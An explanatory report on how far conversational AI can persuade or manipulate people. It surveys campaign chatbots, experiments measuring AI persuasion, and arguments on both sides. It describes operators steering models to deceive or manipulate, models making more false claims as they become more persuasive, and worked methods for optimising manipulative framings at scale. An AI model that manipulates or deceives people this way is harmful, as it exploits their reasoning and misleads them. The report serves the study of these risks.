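# Persuasion and manipulation by conversational AI: whether it is feasible and whether people can be defended against it

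## What AI persuasion is and how its effects are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. In its conversational form, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) exchanges texts or talks by phone with a person to advance a goal that its operator has chosen. The operator may be a political campaign, a company, a charity or a government.

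In the spring of 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used such a system to support Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court. It sent texts from a virtual assistant to more than 1.1 million people on its list of undecided voters. One message, quoted in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), offered to answer any questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters". Over 10,000 people wrote back. Those who asked a question revealed a subject they cared about, and the assistant could then make Taylor's case on that subject.

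Convos, the company that built the assistant, now encourages its clients to open briefly, with a sentence, an introduction and then a question to the voter. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. Convos also tells campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, as its co-founder Tom Carroll explained in KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but by October was using chatbots to text voters.

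### How the agents work

A chat agent consists of a language model, an instruction from the operator, and the conversation so far. Before each reply, the model receives the instruction and the conversation as one long text. The operator's instruction, or system prompt, comes first, and the voter normally never sees it. Any background material follows; for Wisconsin, Convos supplied Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and practical details about the election. The messages from both sides so far come last. The model then adds its reply to the text, one word or part of a word at a time. If a voter mentions in her second message that her mother is in a care home, the model can still use that fact in its ninth reply.

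A model can write persuasively without wanting anything. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that models train on hundreds of billions of words, some of which people wrote to persuade. From such text, a model learns that an instruction like "persuade X to donate money to charity" tends to precede persuasive writing, so it responds to the instruction with persuasive writing, and it will argue the other side if the instruction is changed.

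A telephone agent adds speech recognition, which turns the other person's words into text for the model, and a synthetic voice, which reads the reply aloud (some newer systems handle the sound directly). It also has to respond faster than a texting agent. Carroll promises campaigns a reply within 30 seconds, which is quick for a text, but on a phone call even a few seconds of silence sounds like a dropped line. The agent must also judge when the other person has finished speaking, and stop talking when they interrupt. Developers had a working version by 2023, when Tong and Coster reported in *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* on an agent that phoned voters for a Pennsylvania congressional candidate with no pre-recorded answers. The large experiments of 2025 and 2026 have mostly used typed chat, so researchers know less about the effect of a voice.

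### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In this report, persuasion means any deliberate attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. Deception means planting false beliefs. Rational persuasion, as philosophers use the term, means offering honest reasons and leaving the other person to weigh them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses these terms in much the same way, though some writers reserve "persuasion" for the honest kind.

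Suppose an AI agent texts a voter on behalf of a judicial candidate, and she replies that she worries about burglaries. If the agent describes the candidate's rulings in burglary cases, it is persuading her rationally. If it invents a crime wave, it is deceiving her. If it learns from her messages that she lives alone and dwells on what might happen to her at night, it may well be manipulating her, even if everything it says is true.

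The intent comes from the operator, who sets the goal but need not choose the tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, therefore tested a model under two kinds of instruction. One told the model to use particular manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. The other gave it the hidden goal and let it choose the tactics, but banned deceit and invented facts.

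The usual test for telling manipulation from fair persuasion is whether the person could see how they were influenced and still endorse the result. This test owes much to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are unaware of and could not easily notice if they tried. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument can say what the argument was, whereas someone who discovers they were manipulated feels "played". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion in nearly the same way.

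The test has trouble with obvious forms of influence. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are done openly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) observes, and most people would still call them manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that these are usually attempts at hidden influence that failed to stay hidden, which seems unconvincing for nagging.

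Selecting true facts is a harder case, and much closer to what a campaign agent routinely does. Suppose a judge has decided forty burglary appeals and ruled for the defendant in four. An agent working for her opponent accurately describes those four to a voter who worries about burglaries, and leaves out the other thirty-six. In the agent's defence, every claim is true, the voter can check it, and she knows that a campaign is texting her. Lawyers select their facts like this every day. But the voter now believes that the judge is soft on burglars, and she would probably drop that belief if she saw the full list. The result of the test depends on whether she must see only the reasons she was given or also how they were selected.

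Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of where there may be no clear line between persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues count "relevant facts" as rational and "misrepresenting information" as manipulative, but the four rulings could pass for both. *Interpersonal Manipulation* traces a rival account to the philosopher Robert Noggle and then rejects it. On that account, manipulation is trickery, which means leading someone into a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator thinks is faulty. A campaign that believed the judge was soft would then not be manipulative, and neither would any other sincere partisan. Wording can be a problem as well as omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die.

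An AI agent makes the selection of facts less visible. A television advertisement presents the same facts to everybody, so rivals and reporters can criticize the selection. An agent can select different facts in each private conversation, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that no human reviews most of these conversations.

Because persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation, most experiments measure how much people changed, not whether the means were fair. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two by counting manipulative tactics in the model's messages as well as measuring changes in the participants. But they called the second measure "persuasive efficacy", because honest arguments may have produced some of the change.

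### Reading the experiments

Taylor's wide margin of victory does not show whether the assistant persuaded anyone. She might have won by just as much without it, and the people who replied may have liked her already. To measure the assistant's effect, researchers need a comparable group of people who did not have the persuasive conversation. They can create one by having a computer assign each participant to a group at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party, mood and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the conversation or from chance.

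The control group usually chats with a model too. In the petition-signing experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), control participants discussed neutral subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Both groups therefore spent time chatting, but the model tried to persuade only the treatment group. Control participants in the Google DeepMind study instead read information cards that already favoured one side, so its figures show how much a chat adds to one-sided reading material, not the effect of a chat on its own.

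In a hypothetical experiment, researchers ask 800 people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that their city should charge cars to enter the centre. Half then have a persuasive chat, and the other half have a neutral one.

| Average agreement | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat (400 people) | 50 | 58 | 54 |
| Neutral chat (400 people) | 50 | 51 | 51 |
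| Difference | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The effect is 7 percentage points, which is the treatment group's 8-point rise minus the 1-point rise in the control group, which received no persuasion. To compare this with studies that used other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 28 points, the effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 standard deviations.

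A different 800 people would have given a slightly different figure, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is 28 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 2 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 3 to 11 points. With only 100 people in each group, it would run from about −1 to 15. That range includes zero, so the researchers could not have ruled out that the chat had no effect.

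Intervals from real studies can be read the same way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) estimates the AI's lead over professional canvassers at 5.9 points, with an interval of 4.3 to 7.5, well above zero. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, estimated that covert persuasion moved support for a policy by 1 point, with an interval of −1.6 to 3.7. This interval includes zero, and its upper end makes an effect of even 5 points look unlikely.

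The same effect can look larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. Velez and colleagues also tested a single, openly persuasive conversation, and they reported its effect as 0.36 standard deviations, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points. On a scale from 1 to 5, 0.49 points is about 12% of the scale's length. To get the 21 percentage points, they treated one survey question as a ballot, counting support as a yes and every other answer, including neutral, as a no. If many people are near the line between neutral and mild support, a modest average shift can change many of these hypothetical votes. A percentage-point effect can therefore mean either a shift on a 0 to 100 scale or a change in the share of people who say yes, and headlines rarely specify which.

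It also matters how many participants dropped out and whether researchers surveyed them again later. People who dislike being argued with may quit halfway, which makes the treatment group look more persuaded than it was. In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants dropped out after assignment, too few to distort the results much. In the invented example, 3 of the 7 points, or 43%, remained after a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result, with between 36% and 42% of the original effect remaining after a month.

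### Changing minds and getting people to act

The measures described so far record attitudes, meaning what people say they think. Operators mostly care about behaviour, such as a vote, a purchase or a donation. Moving a slider on a survey takes almost no effort, and some participants may do it to be agreeable. The petition experiments required more effort, because participants who wanted to sign had to enter their name and email address on a real petition site. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

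The two measures can give different results because a person's attitude can change without their behaviour changing, and vice versa. An opponent of a petition whose agreement rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 has changed their attitude a lot but still won't sign. A supporter at 90 who has never got round to signing might do so after a reminder and a link, without any change in their attitude score. Political scientists call the first kind of change persuasion, in a narrower sense than the general term, and the second mobilisation.

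The results fit this picture. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. The researchers checked whether this was because supporters were already at the top of the attitude scale, and concluded that it was not. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between attitude change and signatures produced was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 data points, a moderate link is still possible. A second experiment with eight persuasion strategies found no clear link either, so it is risky to infer effects on behaviour from an attitude study.

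Whom a campaign should text depends on whether it wants to change minds or raise turnout. In a two-candidate race, winning over a committed opponent shifts the margin by two votes and getting a supporter to the polls shifts it by one, but getting the supporter to vote is usually far easier. Defend Our Courts wrote to undecided voters, so its assistant's task was to persuade them. With a list of Taylor's existing supporters and the addresses of their polling places, the campaign could have used the same software to mobilise them, and a survey of opinions would have missed most of the effect.

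## The view that an AI agent can learn what moves a person to act

A campaign that records who signed, donated or turned out can also record what its AI agent said to each person beforehand. Those who think AI persuasion is feasible argue that an agent with enough of these records will learn which reasons and framings lead people to act, and that this requires no great advance in AI.

Kokotajlo (2020) gave an early version of the argument in *Persuasion Tools*. He compares persuasion strategies to engine designs, where a complex engine can outperform a simple one, but only after long refinement. A human persuader can't try the same delicate approach on thousands of similar people, but an AI system with access to millions of conversations could. In his example, the system gets someone to reject a philosophical argument, challenges them to defend the rejection, and changes the subject once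 they are flustered. A week later, it makes the case it was built to make. In his invented figures, 50% of people then go along with it, compared with 10% without the preparation. He expects real progress to be gradual, with defences improving at the same time.

*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes how the same thing could happen within one conversation. The agent tries to influence the person, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat adjusting the heat in a house, with the operator's goal as the temperature setting and the person's replies as the thermometer reading. He expects later systems to read tone of voice, facial expression and even pupil size, and to store whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities works best on each person.

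In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes added that machine learning trains best on short tasks that supply a lot of feedback, and that persuasive chats fit that description. A developer could test advertisements against each other, or pay people to chat and then ask what they think. She calculates that at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, a post for the research group Forethought, rates the persuasiveness of current systems between that of experts and the best humans in short experimental chats, but only between that of ordinary people and professionals in the real world. Linch thinks AI could soon surpass the best humans. Such a system would be something like a better politician than Bill Clinton, and wouldn't need hypnotic power over the mind.

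### Learning from one person and from many

Suppose a hospice charity has an agent that texts people to ask for donations. It begins by drawing out the person's concerns, perhaps by asking whether anyone in the family has needed hospice care. A man replies that his father died in a hospice last year, but that he doesn't trust charities with money. The agent tells him that the hospice is short of night nurses, and frames the request in terms of cost by saying that £20 pays for an hour of a nurse's time. He answers that the last charity he gave to never stopped calling. The agent then offers him a single gift with no further contact, and he gives £15. The system records the concern, the framing, the objection, the offer and the amount, and the next time someone complains about calls, it suggests a single gift sooner.

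Two kinds of learning happen here. Within the conversation, the model doesn't change, so whatever it picked up from the man's messages is gone once the chat ends, unless the operator has stored it. Learning across people happens between conversations, when the operator, or a program working for the operator, compares outcomes and then changes the instruction, the rule for choosing a framing, or the model.

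The agent also gets different evidence from a large population than from one person. It has many chances to learn from a population, but often gets only a yes or a no from each. With one person it has only a handful of chances, but the person replies in words each time. A reply such as "They never stopped calling" explains a refusal that ten thousand yes-or-no answers might never have explained.

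A commenter on the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) suggests how a model could cope with having few chances to test arguments on one person. If it can simulate the person accurately, it can try arguments on the simulation and send only the one that worked. If it can't, it can sort people into groups and learn which arguments work on each group. Another commenter replies that people like Charles Manson, who built a murderous cult, or Daryl Davis, who talked men out of the Ku Klux Klan, did much more than select arguments, and that who was speaking mattered as well as what they said. This seems right, but it is a stronger objection to the possibility of a perfect persuader than to that of one that slightly increases the number of donations.

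### How many conversations it takes

An agent learns across people through repeated trials. Suppose the hospice has twenty framings and doesn't know which works best. If its agent uses the best framing so far, the conversation will probably go well, but the agent will learn little about the other nineteen. It can learn more by trying a little-used framing, at the risk of missing a chance to use a better one. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. One common solution, Thompson sampling, is to choose each framing about as often as the results so far suggest that it is the best. The agent tries all the framings at first and gradually stops using the weak ones.

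To see how much data this takes, start with a simpler plan that gives every framing the same number of conversations. If the average response rate is p and the difference worth finding is d, each framing needs about

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

conversations. The term p(1 − p) measures how much luck affects a yes-or-no result. The 16 comes from two conventional choices: the test should find a real difference 80% of the time, and should report a difference that isn't there only 5% of the time.

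Suppose an ordinary framing gets a donation from 10% of people and a better one gets 12%. The average rate, p, is then 0.11 and the difference, d, is 0.02, so each framing needs 16 × 0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 0.02², or about 3,900 conversations. If the hospice also suspects that different framings suit different types of people, it has to repeat the test for each type.

| What the operator wants to find out | Conversations per framing | Total |
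|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 framings is best, 15% against 10% | 700 | 14,000 |
| Which of 20 framings is best, 12% against 10% | 3,900 | 78,000 |
| Which of 20 framings is best, 11% against 10% | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Which of 20 framings is best for each of ten types of person, 12% against 10% | 3,900 per type | 780,000 |

A national campaign could afford some of these tests. At Barnes's rate of pay, 78,000 ten-minute chats with paid participants would cost about $260,000, and 780,000 would cost $2.6 million. Real voters cost less but are harder to get. The assistant in the Wisconsin court election texted 1.1 million people and got replies from a little over 10,000, enough to compare two framings properly. At that reply rate, getting 78,000 conversations would take more than 8 million texts. The test could still be worthwhile. In a campaign of a million conversations, using a framing with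 a 12% response rate instead of one with a 10% rate in the 922,000 conversations left after the test would bring in about 18,000 more responses.

A small firm with 2,000 conversations a year can't run this test. With twenty framings, each would get 100 conversations, and the best would average 12 sales while the others averaged 10. But the luckiest of the other nineteen would typically produce 15 or 16 sales by chance, so the firm would probably choose the wrong framing. It would do better to compare two very different offers, or to hire a vendor that pools results from many clients.

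The formula doesn't help with a single target, such as a minister or a wealthy widow, because the agent can't make the same first approach to one person 3,900 times. It has to combine what it has learned from other people with whatever this person says.

Some of the example's simplifications make learning look harder than it is. An operator can stop testing bad framings early. If it tests each of the twenty framings in 1,000 conversations and then tests only the top five in full, it needs about 40,000 conversations instead of 78,000, and the best framing makes the top five roughly nine times in ten. The ten types of people also won't be completely different, so the operator can learn something about one type from the results for another.

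Other simplifications make the task look too easy. Comparing twenty framings creates many chances for a false positive, and guarding against them can nearly double the number of conversations needed. Framings also lose their effect over time, and news can overturn a result in a day. The example also assumes that a better framing exists. If all twenty work equally well, the agent will hold 78,000 conversations without finding a better one.

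By the same formula, telling a 50% response from a 10% response, as in Kokotajlo's more dramatic example, takes only about 21 conversations per tactic, which any salesman has in a week. If any simple tactic worked that well, people would have found it long ago. Barnes makes a similar argument from evolution in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and by not being manipulated, so few easy ways to manipulate people should be left. But Kokotajlo's tactic is a sequence of moves. Twenty possible moves in each of three steps make 8,000 sequences, and trying each of them 21 times takes 168,000 conversations, which a large AI system could hold but no human could. So if AI has an advantage here, it probably lies in complicated approaches and in small improvements that a human persuader would never notice.

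### What the operator can observe

All of this assumes that the operator finds out what the person did. A shop sees at once whether a customer buys, and the charity sees whether a donation arrives. A political campaign learns much less, because the vote is secret. In the United States, public records show whether a registered voter voted, but not for whom, and most of these records arrive after the election, too late to improve that campaign's messages.

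The campaign's agent can ask people how they intend to vote, but Barnes warns that their answers are a poor training signal, because they are short-term and people don't always say what they believe. If a fifth of the people the agent has won over deny it, and a twentieth of the rest falsely say they were won over, then two framings that actually win over 12% and 10% of people will appear to win over 14% and 12.5%. Telling the two apart would then take about 8,200 conversations per framing instead of 3,900.

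Random mistakes like these only slow learning, but a bias is worse because the system will learn it. If a flattering framing makes people give friendlier answers without changing their votes, the system will learn to flatter. This is a real danger, since attitude change and signatures were almost unrelated in the petition experiments.

A campaign can see clearly whether people reply to its texts. Distinguishing a 1.1% reply rate from a 0.9% one takes about 40,000 texts for each opening, so a campaign with a list of 1.1 million people can test 27 openings. It could therefore become very good at starting conversations while learning almost nothing about whether those conversations win votes.

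### The largest experiment so far

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports the fullest test of these ideas. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated the position from 0 to 100 on three questions, explained their rating in writing, had the conversation and then rated the position again. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants without revealing this aim. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

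The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, and measured how many points each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word text by the same model | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
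| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Further training on successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| A reward model that picks each reply, open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, leading commercial models | 0.6 |

Larger models were generally more persuasive. The smallest had half a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had hundreds of times more. Among open models given the same chat training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. This pattern did not hold among commercial models, probably because each company finishes its models in its own way. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both apparently much larger, moved them by 10.5 and 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them by 8.6. The gap between the two GPT-4o versions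 is larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. This shows that the way a company finishes a model matters a lot, but OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed between the versions, so we can't tell which changes were responsible.

Changing the AI's instructions was the easiest way to make it more persuasive. The researchers tried eight instructions. One that said only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and one that said to lead with new facts and evidence produced 10.6. Appealing to the listener's own moral values and deep canvassing (listening at length before arguing) both did worse than the plain instruction, although they have a good record among human canvassers. The researchers caution that these techniques may work less well when a machine uses them, because people may find it less empathetic.

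#### Training a model to persuade

Two methods of persuasion post-training are most relevant to the feasibility argument because both use records of past conversations to persuade new people.

The simpler method was to train open models to imitate successful conversations. The researchers took conversations from their first experiment, dropped those with the weakest models, and predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion and traits such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. Training on these added almost nothing to the models' persuasiveness. One likely reason is that the selection picked out persuadable people as much as persuasive messages. Someone whose opinion moved by 40 points may have been ready to change it whatever the model wrote.

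The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. To build it, the researchers cut off each of 56,283 conversations at every turn and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the part before the cut, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In live conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies to each message from the participant, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This resembles the forum commenter's proposal to try out arguments on a simulated person. The researchers also trained the reward model to predict the participant's next message, though mainly to improve its predictions of persuasiveness.

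Llama 3.1 8B is an open model small enough to run on a good laptop. Using a reward model to choose its replies raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, and they conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models.

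That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment tested. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service, so a large commercial model chose each of the small model's replies. The reward model's training data also came from a study with tens of thousands of paid participants. A small group could perhaps train an open reward model instead, and someone else might supply the data, but the experiment didn't test either possibility.

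The reward model helped much less on commercial models. In one experiment it made no difference, and in the next it added 0.8 points. The researchers suggest that these models write 12 very similar replies, which leaves the reward model little to choose from. They also think a better design would gain more, since theirs chose only among replies written under a single instruction. Even so, the plain instruction to use facts gained as much as the reward model did at its best, and it required no training data.

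#### The cost in accuracy

Nearly everything that made the models more persuasive also led them to present more claims as fact. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to use evidence also changes the tone and structure of what it writes.

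The researchers had another AI model with web search check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It judged 81% of the claims more accurate than not, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under the information instruction and 78% of the time under the others. In open models, the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while imitation training raised it by about 5.

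The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its source. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of true ones. But an operator that rewards a model only for persuasion has no reason to remove the errors.

The researchers used statistical predictions to pick out the 500 conversations in which everything favoured persuasion. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 points across all conditions. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 26.1 points. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

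These figures measure opinions immediately after the conversation, and more than half of GPT-4o's effect had faded a month later. The reward model learned to predict opinion change at the end of the chat, so it may have favoured replies whose effect fades quickly. An operator trying to win votes in a later election would do better to train on a follow-up survey, but that takes a month longer and some participants won't answer.

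### Which stage of training helps

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried to separate the effects of different kinds of training. They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already altered to refuse fewer requests. Because it still refused to write persuasively on command, they trained it on web pages of conspiracy theories, which further reduced its refusals. They then trained it on written arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded readers more than the other. This last stage, a form of preference optimisation, makes the model more likely to write like the more persuasive argument in each pair.

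The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups, who read texts on ten political questions. One group read neutral texts, three read texts from the model at successive stages, and one read texts by GPT-4. All but the neutral texts took account of the reader's background and values.

Training on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Further training on preference pairs added 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is roughly −0.2 to 0.2, so preference optimisation could still have a useful effect. The pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage, so the model may have had little new to learn from them.

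Differences between the starting models may explain why imitation helped here but had no effect in the larger study. Hackenburg's team used successful dialogues to train models that could already hold a competent conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues used proper arguments to train a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites. Almost any training on clear argument might have helped that model.

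The most surprising result is that GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral ones did, but in the British experiments a 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points. The prompt may have been poor, or people may have stopped paying attention to each issue when rating ten in a row. The researchers also didn't register their plan in advance, and the effect of training depended on readers' starting views in a way that broke an assumption of the main analysis. The study supports the claim that training can make a small model more persuasive, but it is weak evidence about which stage matters.

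### Which steps experiments have shown

The evidence is strongest for the step from records to better persuasion. The reward model learned from one set of conversations and made open models more persuasive with new people. But the British researchers ran this cycle only once, and the feasibility argument requires the improved agent to produce new records that improve it again. Over many rounds, the gains might build up, or they might shrink as they did with the commercial models, where the reward model had less scope to help.

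The evidence that AI persuades people by adjusting to them during a conversation is weaker than it seems. Conversations did persuade people more than fixed texts, as Rosenberg's thermostat analogy would lead us to expect. But the fixed text was 200 words long and the conversation lasted nine minutes, so people in the conversation also had more time and read many more claims. A better test would show some participants a conversation the model had held with somebody else, giving them just as much material but none of it adjusted to them. If the live conversation still persuaded people more, the adjustment would explain the difference. Tests that gave models information about the participant found only small gains in persuasion, which suggests that fitting the message to the person may matter less than the argument implies.

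For political persuasion, it is still an inference that an AI system can learn from what people do. Both training studies rewarded or measured changes in what people said they thought. The same methods could use purchases or donations as the reward, which would be technically easier because a sale is a clearer signal than a slider on a survey. But the gains might not be the same size. A system trained on sales might learn to offer discounts or send reminders if these work better than any argument.

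These experiments give the least support to Rosenberg's prediction about faces, voices and pupils, since every participant typed or read, and to the idea of an agent that studies one person for months. Such an agent would have more chances with that person than a nine-minute chat allows, but it would still get each chance only once, and the person would be learning about the agent too.

Linch argues that if AI had already mastered persuasion, the industries that depend on persuasion should have adopted it as eagerly as software companies adopted AI for programming. As far as Linch can tell, they use it only about as much as other office workers do. Companies may be slow to adopt it, or may keep their results private. Or the experiments may have removed the hardest part of persuasion, which is getting people to engage at all. The British participants had signed up for a paid survey and agreed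 to talk, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt how many people would choose to spend nine minutes on a dense political argument with a machine.

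## The view that scarce attention keeps AI persuasion weak

Unlike a paid participant in an experiment, a voter can delete a persuasive message unread. Sceptics think this difference matters more than any improvement in the model. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

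The sceptics mostly accept the laboratory results. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, agrees that the best models now beat the best human persuaders researchers can find, but he calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". He argues that participants give the model their attention, trust it by default and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. He may be wrong about how strongly they hold their beliefs, since people mostly join paid surveys for the money, often before they know the subject. But he is right that a doorstep canvasser first has to get people to listen.

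### Getting a hearing

A message has to reach someone before it can persuade them, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, "receive" and "accept". A low rate at either step limits how many people are persuaded. If 5% (an invented figure) of the roughly 10,000 people who answered the Wisconsin texts changed their vote, that would be about 500 votes, and an agent twice as persuasive would add another 500. Even an agent that persuaded everyone who replied would have changed the votes of only about 1% of the 1.1 million people on the campaign's list.

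On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a similar point about written propaganda. The American writer Alex Berenson already produces more arguments against Covid vaccines than most people will ever read, so a million automated writers like him would add little. Which arguments people see depends on media coverage and their own habits. Tailoring the arguments might help a bit, but once ten writers are making the same case to different audiences, Alexander doubts that another hundred would make much difference.

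AI makes writing almost free, but the operator still has to pay to reach people. Simon reports that when Chen's team included that cost, persuading a voter cost $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. That saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, also quote the team's view that traditional campaign methods are currently much easier to scale up than AI ones.

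One reply is that 500 votes can decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A campaign can't know in advance which race will be that close, and both sides spend heavily on the ones that look close. But a party with agents working in fifty tight districts is more likely to be active in one that a few hundred votes will decide.

An operator can also keep texting people, because each text costs little to send. If every text had an independent 1% chance of a reply, twenty texts would draw a reply from 18% of people. In practice the chances aren't independent, because someone who ignored three texts will probably ignore the fourth or block the number. Simon and Altay describe a study that exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Advertisements can't answer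 questions, so a series of chats might do better, but only with people who keep replying.

Assistants and companions avoid the problem of scarce attention because the user starts the conversation. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* describes the hundreds of millions of people who use tools like ChatGPT each week as a "captive audience", and *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) notes that people increasingly use such tools instead of search engines. Simon and Altay answered in 2025 that no AI company had announced plans to let parties target users through its chatbot, and that many countries would restrict such targeting. They concede that a company might steer users for its own ends, but expect that people would notice and object.

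This makes the reply strong for a few operators but weak for the rest. A company that runs a popular assistant has its users' attention every day, and so does anyone who can pay or pressure that company. A congressional candidate in West Virginia still has to get voters' attention by other means, such as texting them.

### Loyalties and habits

Most voters already have a party, a circle of friends and a set of opinions when an AI agent reaches them, and a single good conversation has to compete with all the others they have before and after it. Simon and Altay cite the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, whose best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections.

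Simon and Altay extend this argument to AI companions by comparing them with long-term romantic partners. Couples live together and trust each other, yet they seem to change each other's politics only slightly, and most people chose a partner who already agreed with them. Simon and Altay infer that a chatbot should not have much more influence than a spouse. The comparison is weaker than it looks because few people spend a marriage trying to change their partner's vote, and there is little change to observe in couples who agreed from the start. By contrast, the operator of a companion app could pursue one goal for years, using records of what had worked on other users.

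Loyalty also protects some decisions much better than others. Alexander observes that people rarely change their minds about communism or capitalism, even under pressure from friends, so a bot's owner would do better to promote a Ponzi scheme or make people feel slightly warmer towards a company. Few people have a lifelong attachment to a judicial candidate or a brand of boiler. Loyalty is therefore a good reason to doubt that chatbots will swing many votes for president, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will influence purchases or obscure elections.

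### Strangers, bots and disguise

People are wary of strangers who want something from them. Alexander writes that, because he is a well-known blogger, many people already feign friendship to win his support, and he can ignore almost all of them. He engages with people he knows, people others vouch for, and people who have said something interesting. Bots might fare even worse than human strangers. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics.

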